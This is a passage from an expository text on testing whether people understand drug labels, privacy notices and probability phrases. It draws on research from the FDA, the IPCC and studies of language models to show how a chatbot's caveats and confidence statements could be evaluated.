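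The women may have already known about the risk from their doctors. Four of them turned the drug down for a reason that was unrelated to their cancer or otherwise wrong, and only ten of the 206 had limited literacy. The result still suggests that a comprehension test on the general public can underestimate how well a warning works among the people it is meant for.

### From choosing to using

In the third kind of test, an actual-use study, people take the drug home. A company that needs to know how people would behave has to watch them use the drug. The FDA states in its 2010 guidance that comprehension data "do not predict consumer behavior", and it advises companies not to ask participants what they intend to do.

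Opill works only if women take it every day at about the same time. In the comprehension test, 99% understood that they should take one tablet daily. In the actual-use study, 883 people used the drug for up to 24 weeks and recorded their doses in an electronic diary. The company wanted to show that at least 85% of them took a tablet on at least 85% of days. Its own estimate was 85%, but the study missed the target because the interval ran from 82% to 87%, and its lower end was below 85%. The packets carried an earlier version of the label than the one in the comprehension test, so the two results are less comparable than they appear.

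A worse problem with the diaries was that 261 people, 30% of the total, reported taking more tablets than they had received. The FDA found this by comparing the diaries with the number of tablets handed out. The company had paid participants for each day they filled in the diary and suspected that some had kept making entries for the money, but the FDA considered this speculative. When the FDA counted everyone with an impossible record as a failure, the share who took the pill properly fell to 59%. Only the tablet counts revealed that the diaries were unreliable. Clicks on sources provided the same kind of check in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

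The FDA nevertheless approved Opill for sale without a prescription. When used correctly, it is more effective than the contraceptives that were already available over the counter.

### What an open-book test leaves out

Some of the gap between answers and behaviour comes from how the comprehension test works. The interviewer gives people the label and time to read it, then asks about particular parts. Catlin and Brass point out that the questions draw attention to the relevant warnings. At home, people may never read those warnings. In one survey Catlin and Brass cite, only 48% of respondents said they always read the instructions before taking an over-the-counter painkiller. The test therefore doesn't measure whether people would notice a caveat on their own, and it reveals little about whether they would read it.

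It also doesn't measure what people remember. Ryan and Costello-White note that people may read a label once and later rely on memory. They propose adding a recall test and asking about people's beliefs before and after they read the label, to see what the label changed. They tried this with 94 students and three versions of an aspirin label: the standard American format, connected prose, and the same sentences in random order. The standard format made facts easier to find than the random order did, but it was no better for remembering them or for correcting mistaken beliefs. Labels that are easy to search do well on an open-book test, but being easy to search helps little when someone has put the box away or is using a chatbot without its help page open.

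The FDA's comprehension test also lacks a comparison group, but researchers can add one. Pike-McCrudden's *Rationale for the Current Drug Facts Label Format* describes how the FDA, when developing its standard label format, showed 1,202 adults either an old or a new design. Half the participants also expected questions about a food label, which divided their attention. People read the new design faster and searched it more accurately, but they did no better on some questions about the product than people who saw the old one.

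### Leaflets and safety symbols

European regulators use a much smaller test for the leaflets inside medicine packets. Under the European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, a company typically interviews 20 people in two rounds of ten. Each person has to find a piece of information in the leaflet and then explain it. The guideline's benchmark is that 90% find it and 90% of those understand it, or about 16 people out of 20 for each question.

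Sixteen out of 20 is 80%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. A result like that is weak evidence about the population as a whole, and it would fail any target the FDA is likely to set. The European test is better suited to finding faults, because the company can fix a confusing passage after the first ten interviews and try again with the next ten. It also checks whether people can find information separately from whether they understand it. This is worth copying, because people who can't say what a chatbot's help page means may never have found the right paragraph.

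The American standard for safety symbols, ANSI Z535.3, sets a pass mark of 85% correct answers, with no more than 5% "critical confusions", meaning answers that are the opposite of the intended message or could lead someone into danger. The international standard ISO 9186 describes methods for testing symbols, and researchers often use it with a lower pass mark of about 67% from an older ISO standard for safety signs.

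The limit on critical confusions would be valuable for AI caveats. Suppose 88% of people understand a disclaimer and the other 12% take it as a sign that the system is unusually trustworthy, as some participants did in *The Transparency Trap*. The disclaimer would fail under the American rule for symbols despite its respectable comprehension rate.

### Three questions about a chatbot

The same approach works for a chatbot if its statement of limitations is specific enough to have a correct reading. Take this invented one: "This assistant can be wrong even when it sounds certain. It has no information about events after January 2026. Before you act on a medicine dose, check it with a pharmacist or the packet leaflet." A tester could ask these three questions, with the statement in view:

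| Question | Correct answer | Mistakes to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning.** The assistant answers Maria without expressing any doubt. What does its certainty tell her about whether the answer is right? | She can't count on it. The answer may still be wrong. | It must be right. It must be wrong. |
| **Application.** David asks how many ibuprofen tablets he can take in a day, and the assistant says six. What should he do next? | Check the number with a pharmacist or the leaflet before taking any. | Take six. Ask the assistant whether it is sure. |
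| **What the statement doesn't cover.** Lena asks how much notice she must give her landlord. What does the statement tell her about how often answers like this are wrong? | Nothing, beyond the fact that they can be wrong. | Only medical answers can be wrong. Legal answers are usually wrong. |

All three questions are open-ended because people given a list of choices could pick whatever sounds most careful. The third serves the same purpose as the asthma question in the Plan B test, but it can detect two opposite errors. Some people will assume that a topic is safe because the statement doesn't mention it, and others will take a general warning to mean that everything is probably false. The interviewer should ask the third question before the one about David, which might otherwise lead people to think that medicine is the only subject to worry about.

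The target for each question should depend on how much harm a misreading could do. A tester might set a target of 90% for David's question and 85% for Maria's. The tester would also need a comparison group, because many people would tell David to check the leaflet anyway.

In a chatbot version of the self-selection study, each participant would bring a question they had recently asked a chatbot, read the statement, and say whether it meant they should check the answer they got, and why. The interviewer would then ask what they had planned to do with the answer. Someone who had asked about "headaches", for example, might have been choosing a dose for a child.

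## Experiments with privacy notices

Privacy researchers often present a company's privacy policy in several ways, randomly assign each participant to one version, and ask everyone the same questions. This lets them compare how well people understand each version, whereas a medicine-label test shows only whether one label met its target for comprehension. Some researchers have also checked whether the questions have right answers, since even lawyers disagree about what privacy policies mean.

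### Rival versions of one policy

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) gave 749 internet users a policy from one of six companies, including Disney, IBM and Walmart, with the company's name changed to "Acme". Some participants read the company's own prose. Others read a "layered" notice (a one-page summary with a link to the full policy) or a bulleted report from Privacy Finder, a program that generates standard wording from a machine-readable policy. About 50 people read each version. Participants could look at the text while answering questions about it. The possible answers were yes, no or "the policy does not say", so guessing would have scored about 33%.

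| Question | What the reader had to do | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the site use cookies? | Find the word "cookie" | 91% | 2.3 min |
| Is there a link for leaving the email marketing list? | Recognize this as "opting out" and find the link | 61% | 4.7 min |
| Can Acme share your email address with marketers? | Work out what phrases like "trusted third parties" cover | 60% | 5.3 min |
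| Can Acme use your phone number for telemarketing? | Piece together several passages | 46% | 6.7 min |

On the telemarketing question, 61% of Privacy Finder readers answered correctly, compared with 39% of those who read the prose and 28% of those with a layered notice, a worse result than guessing would give. Privacy Finder requires companies to disclose whether they telemarket. Readers of layered notices apparently looked for the answer in the summary and didn't click through to the full policy when it wasn't there. They still rated their notices easier to understand than the other readers rated theirs. A chatbot banner that links to a help page has the same layout, and users may also assume the banner covers everything.

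McDonald and colleagues concede that "does not say" was arguably a correct answer where a policy was vague. When they counted it as correct, the difference between formats on the telemarketing question was no longer statistically significant, so Privacy Finder's clearest advantage depends on how that answer is marked. The formats also differed in content as well as presentation, because companies had put different information into them. For three of the six companies, the right answer to the opt-out question was "no" in the prose version and "yes" in the Privacy Finder report.

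A format modelled on food nutrition labels did better. Patrick Gage Kelley, Cranor and two colleagues developed it through focus groups and a laboratory study, published in 2009 and 2010. Their label is a table with the same layout and the same four symbols for every company. In their largest experiment, summarized in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers*, they randomly assigned 764 people to the full table, a shorter table, a short text with standard wording, a layered notice or a full policy, and scored them on 15 questions. People given either table or the short text answered significantly more questions correctly than those given the full policy, and finished 26% to 32% faster. The short text did well without a table, so standard wording probably accounts for much of the gain.

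Many of the questions required people to find a fact in a row or column, or in the matching passage of text. Questions that required comparing two companies remained difficult. When people read just one policy, all five groups said they were confident they understood it, despite the large differences in their scores. Asking users whether they understand an AI system's caveat would probably be just as uninformative.

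### Whether a policy has one right reading

All these scores depend on the researchers' answer key being right. *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues, 2015) tested that assumption by giving the same policies to three groups: privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers who stood in for typical internet users. The policies came from shopping, news and entertainment companies. Each group answered nine questions about what data the company collected, how it used them and how long it kept them.

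The groups agreed about some kinds of data collection and deletion. They disagreed most about whether and how companies share data. The experts differed from one another as well as from the students and crowd workers. Reidenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguous wording stops the policies from giving the public effective notice. Some of what looks like poor comprehension is therefore caused by the text, and more careful reading wouldn't fix it.

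In a hypothetical case, ten experts read a sentence about email addresses in a privacy notice. Six think it allows the company to share the addresses, and four think it doesn't. If a tester treats the majority view as correct, the experts score 60%. Two of them picked at random would agree only 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A public score of 55% would look poor against a target of 85%, but it is close to the experts' own score, so it shows almost nothing about how well the public reads.

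A tester can guard against this by first giving the questions to several people who know the system well. If they disagree about what a caveat implies, the tester should rewrite the caveat or drop the question. If they agree that the caveat doesn't settle the matter, "it doesn't say" is the correct answer, as it was for Lena's question about her landlord. Ten engineers would probably agree that "AI can make mistakes" allows for a wrong dose. They might split on whether it means people should check a film's release date, in which case a comprehension rate for that question would mean very little.

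Experts would find it harder to agree on a hedge, since it has no author they could ask.

### Simpler notices that changed nothing

Better formats don't always help. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) had a market research firm survey people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before answering, people saw either one of six versions of a privacy notice or a blank screen. The policy was the same in each version, but the notices ranged from following all the usual advice on clear writing (clear titles, concrete examples, active language, readable type) to following none of it.

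Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simplifying a privacy notice had little or no effect on what people understood, how willing they were to share personal information, or what rights they expected. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the clearest notice told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said, and so were those who saw a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless, so to head off suspicion, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data.

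This finding can be reconciled with the nutrition-label study because people in that study were given a notice and told to look things up in it, while people in the survey came across the notice while doing something else. As with the aspirin labels, a good layout makes facts easier to find but does little for people who aren't looking for them.

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 293 parents of young children were asked to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Everyone had to scroll through the same policy, in one of six designs, and then take a six-question quiz without looking back. Passing required five correct answers. In three of the designs, people who failed learned which answers were wrong, reviewed the material and tried again.

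| Design | Average first score | Passed first time | Passed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 52% | 17% | no second try |
| Key terms highlighted | 54% | 19% | no second try |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 54% | 21% | 35% |
| Plain text, then a slide summary | 60% | 42% | 54% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 63% | 31% | no second try |
| Highlighted, in timed sections, with explanations | 52% | 15% | 44% |

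The differences in average score weren't statistically significant. Among the pass rates, only the difference between the slides and the timed sections with explanations remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 50 people per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain. Still, highlighting the sentences that contained the answers raised the average score by only two points, which suggests that much of the benefit of a better format disappears once people can no longer see the notice.

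The results of the second attempts also need careful interpretation. Two thirds of the people who retook the quiz improved, but they already knew which answers to change. They also got at least a fifth of their previously correct answers wrong, so some of those correct answers had probably been guesses. Meanwhile, 85% of all participants said they understood the app's privacy terms.

### Reading, expectations and stakes

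Perhaps simpler notices fail because people don't read them. A study cited in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) found that, outside experiments, only one or two in a thousand software shoppers open the licence agreement. Forcing people to scroll doesn't solve this. Half the parents who saw Ma and colleagues' plain-text policy spent ten seconds or less on it. With timed sections, the median time rose to 55 seconds.

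Even when people read a notice closely, its wording may not change what they think they agreed to. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) showed large samples of Americans short excerpts from real policies on matters such as Google's automated scanning of emails. Some excerpts described the practice explicitly, while others were so vague that courts had ruled they didn't tell users about it. Many people read the excerpts closely, yet those who saw the explicit wording responded no differently from those who saw the vague wording. Both groups believed they had agreed to the scanning, even though they found it creepy. Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers go by the wording, while other people also draw on experience and assume that companies are allowed to do such things.

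People also have expectations about particular products. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025), 190 people read an app's description and said whether the app could collect, use and possibly share sensitive information about them. For dating apps, 66% agreed that it could, compared with 37% for news apps. Agreement rose significantly after they looked at the store's privacy information. People can learn more from a notice about a news app, because fewer of them expect it to collect such data. Similarly, an AI caveat may change more minds about a topic that seems safe than about medical answers, which many people already distrust.

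Low stakes are another possible reason for the lack of effect. *Cognitive Economic Curves* (Bucher, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) varied the stakes. Each of its 300 participants made 36 decisions about imaginary apps. The screen listed five "red flags", such as tracking the phone's location, and a policy below showed which applied. Participants won coins for accepting an app with at most two red flags, lost the same number for accepting one with more, and neither won nor lost coins for rejecting an app. The amount at stake was 0, 5 or 50 coins, and each coin from one randomly chosen decision gave a 1% chance of winning $8.

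People made better decisions when more coins were at stake, with most of the improvement between 0 and 5 coins. They also did better with short, focused policies, by about the same amount at every stake, including zero. Low stakes may therefore explain why people do badly with privacy notices in general, but they don't explain why simplification helped in one study and not in another. The task is a better explanation, because Bucher and colleagues told people what to look for and left the policy on the screen, much as the nutrition-label researchers did.

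The payoffs also made it possible to count two kinds of error separately. Adding ten irrelevant items to a policy made people reject more good apps, while long-winded wording made them accept more bad ones. The irrelevant items worsened decisions more overall. Readability formulas based on word and sentence length missed this because they don't measure how much of a text is irrelevant. A chatbot's page of limitations could use short, plain sentences and still work badly if most of it is irrelevant to the user's question.

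In the sexual-health survey, by contrast, the researchers couldn't tell which choice was right for each person, because someone who understands that a company will sell her answers may not mind. Ma and colleagues found something similar in the three designs that let parents consent whatever their score. Of the 110 parents who failed the quiz, 107 consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Understanding may still influence consent, since the parents were only imagining that their child wanted the app, and its policy may have contained nothing that an informed parent would refuse.

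### Explaining a guarantee about probabilities

Some privacy notices have to explain a mathematical promise. Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise to the results drawn from a database, so that any result is almost as likely whether or not one particular person's record is included:

probability of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without it

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result. If ε is 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times. The same limits apply to leaving the record out. A company that advertises differential privacy has to put a statement about probabilities into words that people can use, which is difficult in much the same way as explaining that a chatbot is "70% confident".

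In the standard version of differential privacy, the company holds everyone's true answers and adds noise before publishing any results. In the local version, each person's phone adds noise before sending anything. Suppose an app asks whether you have ever used drugs. Your phone tosses a coin and sends the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A true "yes" then arrives as "yes" three times in four, and a true "no" arrives as "yes" one time in four. The company can estimate how common drug use is without knowing whether your own answer is true. Because the local version doesn't require anyone to trust the company, people who understand both should be more willing to share data under it.

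Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, used this prediction as a test. Participants imagined installing a health app and decided whether to share each of 14 pieces of information, from their height to their history of substance use. Each person read about only one version of the technique. When the descriptions focused on definitions, people agreed to let the app's server use their data for 54% of the questions under the standard version and 50% under the local one, the opposite of what the guarantees would justify. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the names of companies that use each version, so people may have been responding to the brands.

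Explaining more of the mechanism had a mixed effect. People who read that the phone adds noise to data before sending it were better at recognizing the technique in a check question. But they also chose more often to keep sensitive data on the phone, perhaps because they wrongly concluded from the explanation that the protection applied only there.

The descriptions that worked best told people whether their privacy depended on trusting the company. In an experiment with 468 people, participants who saw such descriptions withheld 13.6% of the information under the standard version of the technique and 10.9% under the local one. The result was almost identical when the descriptions omitted the word "local", so the word itself wasn't responsible. In a separate test with 540 people and five questions about consequences, participants also understood more when the descriptions spelled out the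 implications.

The same approach would work for an AI's stated confidence. A tester could show one group an answer marked 60% and another group the same answer marked 95%, then see whether the second group relied on it more. This would show whether the number affects how much people rely on the answer, but not whether they understand the number. The comparison also needs to include people who haven't passed a check question. Xiong and colleagues excluded participants who failed theirs twice, so their results on sharing may overstate how well the descriptions would work for everyone.

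The descriptions conveyed the kind of protection but not its amount. The researchers doubted that ordinary users could choose a value of ε and expected them to rely on experts. A participant could therefore answer correctly without realizing that the same technique protects people far better when ε is 0.1 than when it is 5. A chatbot's confidence score, by contrast, conveys only an amount.

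## What readers take uncertain words and numbers to mean

Readers can see how high a confidence score is but may disagree about what it measures. Readers of weather forecasts have had this problem for decades.

### What "30%" refers to

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York. Each person imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and chose the best and worst of three readings: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

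When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's. Two thirds of New Yorkers chose this reading, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common choice there was that it would rain "30% of the time" the next day. Europeans also picked the meteorologists' reading as the worst more often than either of the other two. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

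Most people could restate 30% correctly, for instance as "3 in 10", but didn't understand what it was 30% of. A forecast for a single day doesn't mention its reference class, the set of cases that the probability counts over, so people supply their own. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

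People who had lived with rain probabilities for more of their lives were more likely to choose the meteorologists' interpretation, but the correlation was only 0.2. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class in the forecast, though they didn't test whether this works.

A survey's results also depend on which wrong answers it includes. In an earlier survey of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, only 3% chose "30% of the time" and 3% chose "30% of the area". The most popular answer, chosen by 56%, was a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, rather than at any given point in it. That answer is wrong, and it wasn't an option in the five-city survey. A tester who writes the options for a question about an AI caveat could also leave out the most common misreading, so it is safer to begin with open questions.

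Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among people who chose the meteorologists' reading, 54% among those who chose "time" and 51% among those who chose "region". These averages were so close that a researcher who recorded only umbrella use would hardly have noticed that people disagreed about whether it was certain to rain.

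Readers could also interpret a chatbot's "70% confident" in different ways. They could take it to mean that 70% of the statements in the answer are right, or that 70% of the sources agree. The most useful meaning is that about 70 of every 100 answers with this score are right, but that rate can vary with the subject of the question. Suppose a system marks 1,000 answers "70%", and 100 of them are about medicines. It gets 52 of those right, along with 648 of the other 900. The score is accurate for the whole set, since 700 of the 1,000 answers are correct, but it is much too high for someone asking about ibuprofen, because only 52% of the medicine answers are correct.

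### Words with official meanings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines phrases such as "very likely" as ranges of probability. Researchers can use these definitions to test whether readers understand the phrases as the IPCC intended.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw the uncertainty expressed only in words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a range of numbers beside each phrase.

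| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the text | Median estimate, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, readers' median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Including numbers in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

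The wording of the sentences may explain some of the trouble with the negative phrases. The researchers reworded four sentences to get enough examples, and some of these had double negatives, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who lost track of the negatives would give a high number even if she knew what "unlikely" meant.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study that found the same pattern, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

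Half of the study kept the numerical definitions in a separate table, as the IPCC does, and the other half put them in the sentence. Putting the numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the share of estimates within the official range for the extreme phrases, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". The gains were smaller for "unlikely" (37% to 43%) and "likely" (38% to 48%). The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which is a good reason to include them in a caveat that a company plans to translate.

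Most people who read "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave a best estimate outside that range. They may have been reporting their own views about the climate, although they were asked what the authors meant. The IPCC's scale is also confusing because its ranges overlap. A 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with a scale that avoids this problem. US intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. The 924 participants, just over half of them from Australia, read sentences from intelligence reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each phrase. The researchers then calculated how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

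overlap = width of the part the two ranges share ÷ width from the lowest value in either range to the highest

For example, if a reader gives 1–15% for "very unlikely" and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap | Best estimates in the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
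| Words, with numbers that appear under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it. If a chatbot company defines "likely" on a help page, an even smaller share of readers will probably look, since they aren't taking part in a study about it.

The result for brackets shows little more than that people can find a word's intended meaning when it is given next to the word, because a participant can get full marks by copying the numbers. Gigerenzer and colleagues' respondents could also repeat "30%" accurately, but that doesn't show they understood it.

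Another approach is to change the definitions to match how readers understand the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American answers from the multi-country study to find the cut-offs that best separated the four phrases. The resulting ranges were 65–100% for "very likely", 45–65% for "likely", 15–45% for "unlikely" and 0–15% for "very unlikely". The new ranges fitted 44% of British estimates and 41% of Australian ones, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges.

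Part of that gain was automatic, because the new range for "very likely" is 35 percentage points wide, up from 10. A range that wide is also of little use to someone deciding on a dose, because "very likely" could mean a 99% chance that the figure is right, which they would probably accept, or a 66% chance, which they would probably reject.

Wintle and colleagues also examined whose answers overlapped most with the official ranges. People who scored higher on a five-question numeracy test had more overlap (a correlation of 0.25), older people had slightly less, and education made no detectable difference. These correlations cover only people who had some access to the official numbers, so numerate people may have been better at using the numbers, or more willing to, without interpreting the words themselves any differently. In either case, someone testing a numerical caveat should measure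 numeracy, much as drug companies measure literacy, and report results for people who score low.

### Why averages mislead

Most of these studies report averages or medians, which can look right when many individual readers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot's answers containing the word "probably" are right 70% of the time. Two groups of ten people estimate how likely such an answer is to be right. Everyone in both groups will check a medicine dose unless they think it is at least 80% likely to be correct.

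| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | ten people say 70% | five say 50%, five say 90% |
| Average estimate | 70% | 70% |
| Average error per person | 0 points | 20 points |
| People who check the dose | 10 | 5 |

Half of Group B would take the tablets without checking, but if a study reported only the average, both groups would appear to understand the word perfectly.

People also disagree about what "possible" means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that in older studies some people put it near 0% and others near 50%. The average in the benchmark the paper uses is about 37%, but few people gave an answer close to that. Ulmer and colleagues report a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%.

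Readers agree more about what "likely" means than about what "unlikely" means. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of best estimates (roughly, how far a typical answer was from the average) was 13 points for "likely" and "very likely", and 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". This favours positive wording in a caveat, because readers should agree more about the meaning of "this answer is likely to be right" than about the meaning of "this answer is unlikely to be wrong".

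Ulmer and colleagues note that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is common or has severe consequences. The percentage people attach to "probably" in a weather forecast may therefore not apply to advice about drug doses, so a tester should test the phrase in the kind of answer where users will see it.

### Ratings of chatbot sentences

Chatbots often express doubt in ways that no official scale covers, such as "if memory serves" or "my best guess is". Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected human ratings of such sentences for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). They had four language models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal to answer, and sampled 10,000 sentences from the answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, scored the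 confidence of each sentence from 0 to 100. Each sentence got five ratings.

The researchers then removed most of the disagreement. They calculated the average and standard deviation of the ratings at each confidence level, using only workers who had followed the instruction to score every refusal 0. They then dropped any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the average. If all the ratings had followed the same bell curve, about 68% would have remained. Only 12,762 ratings, or 26%, did, and only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings required for the final test set.

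Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as scores of 100 for refusals. Others may have come from attentive people who read "I believe" differently from the majority. Tao and colleagues say that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable score for "I believe the answer is apple". Their dataset is useful for finding the typical reading of a sentence, but it can't show how many people read it differently.

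Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took a different route and pooled human ratings of 115 phrases from older psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The list includes several hedges that chatbots use:

| Phrase | Average human value |
|---|---|
| I think it's | 63% |
| I'm not completely confident, but I think it's | 60% |
| I can't say for sure, but I think it's | 57% |
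| I'm not certain, but it could be | 56% |
| I could be wrong, but I think it's | 53% |
| Don't know | 43% |

Each of these values comes from 96 ratings. Adding "I could be wrong, but" to "I think it's" lowered the average by ten points, while "I'm not completely confident, but" lowered it by only three. Readers may therefore change their estimates very little when a chatbot's answer begins with a phrase like this, even if they notice it.

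The percentages need some caution because the older studies asked different questions. One used a seven-point scale, which Duan and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 1. A middle rating therefore becomes 50%, even if the person didn't think the chance of being right was 50%. Mixing methods probably explains why "absolutely certain" has a lower value in the full list (92%) than "certain" (96%).

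### Language models as stand-in readers

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so a tester might ask a language model what a caveat means instead. Petridis and colleagues found some support for this approach. They asked 19 models to turn 11 phrases into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times per phrase, and compared the answers with a human benchmark from 20 older studies. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people did, and their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

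For most of the other phrases, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The models' values for opposite phrases also came closer to adding up to 100%, as the values for exact opposites would. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' values add up to about 96%, and people's average values add up to 85%.

The errors on whole sentences are larger than the close match on "even chance" would suggest. Tao and colleagues report that GPT-5's estimates had a mean squared error of 183 against the average human ratings, or a typical error of about 14 points. A much smaller model that they trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points. The researchers removed unusual readers before calculating the averages used for both comparisons.

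Duan and colleagues report far bigger differences. In their comparison, "very likely" corresponds to 85% for people and 36% for GPT-4o, and "likely" to 66% for people and 0% for GPT-4o. They didn't get GPT-4o's values by asking it what the phrases meant, but by calculating which values best predicted whether its answers to science questions were right, given the phrases in them. GPT-4o's values therefore reflect how it uses the words, and a model could use "likely" badly in its own answers but still interpret it well in someone else's.

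A model's own knowledge is a more serious problem for a comprehension test. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. The sentences used 14 uncertainty phrases and made claims that readers couldn't check, such as that somebody's boss has two pets. Seven of the ten models they tested gave answers much like people's.

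The researchers then used statements known to be true or false, such as ones about the capital of Peru. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the statement shouldn't have mattered. But the models gave higher numbers for true statements than for false ones with the same phrase, and this bias was much larger than in people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may show less of it. The bias is hard to avoid in a test of caveats because people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. The woman with the bad back has only "probably six" to go on, but a model playing her part may already have the correct limit from its training data.

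Belem and colleagues' main measure of human-like reading can make models look better than they are. It scores each answer by the share of people who gave the same one. Suppose 40% of people say that "probably" means 70%, 30% say 60% and 30% say 80%. A model that always answers 70% scores 0.40, while a person picked at random scores 0.34 on average (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). The model scores higher because it always gives the most common answer. Belem and colleagues recognize that the measure penalizes departures from that answer, and add another that compares the full spread of responses.

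A model can still help with early drafts by ranking candidate phrases by strength or flagging a word like "possible" as a poor choice. It can't supply a comprehension rate, which depends on how many people read the caveat and how many misread it. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the people who had a link to the table of definitions never opened it, whereas a model processes whatever text the tester gives it. Asking one model the same question 300 times would produce a narrow confidence interval only for that model's answers.

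## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its errors

A person can understand a caveat correctly and still end up with a false belief, because the caveat itself may be wrong. Suppose a chatbot marks 100 answers "90% confident" and only 60 of them are right. Ana correctly takes the mark to mean that about 90 of the answers are right, so she overestimates the chatbot's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Ben never trusts such marks and guesses 60, which happens to be right, but he would have guessed 60 whatever the stated confidence was.

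A comprehension test of a confidence score needs two answer keys. The wording key records what the caveat says, and the accuracy key records how often answers with that caveat are right. Suppose a caveat says that 90 in 100 answers are right, but only 60 in 100 are. A reader who takes it to mean 90 in 100 has understood the caveat and been misled by it. A tester with only the wording key would pass the caveat without learning that it misleads readers. If the tester had only the accuracy key, they would mark the reader wrong and conclude that the caveat needs clearer wording, when the problem is that its stated number is too high.

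Researchers can draw up the accuracy key without any users. They need a model, a set of questions with known answers, and a way to measure the model's confidence.

### Four ways to get a confidence level

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had GPT-3 write a figure such as "61%" after its answer. This works with any model that produces text, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities researchers can't see. But like a hedge, the figure may partly reflect how people usually write.

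Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words, such as "medium confidence", and convert the words into numbers. Lin and colleagues used five levels, each covering 20 percentage points, and converted each level to its midpoint.

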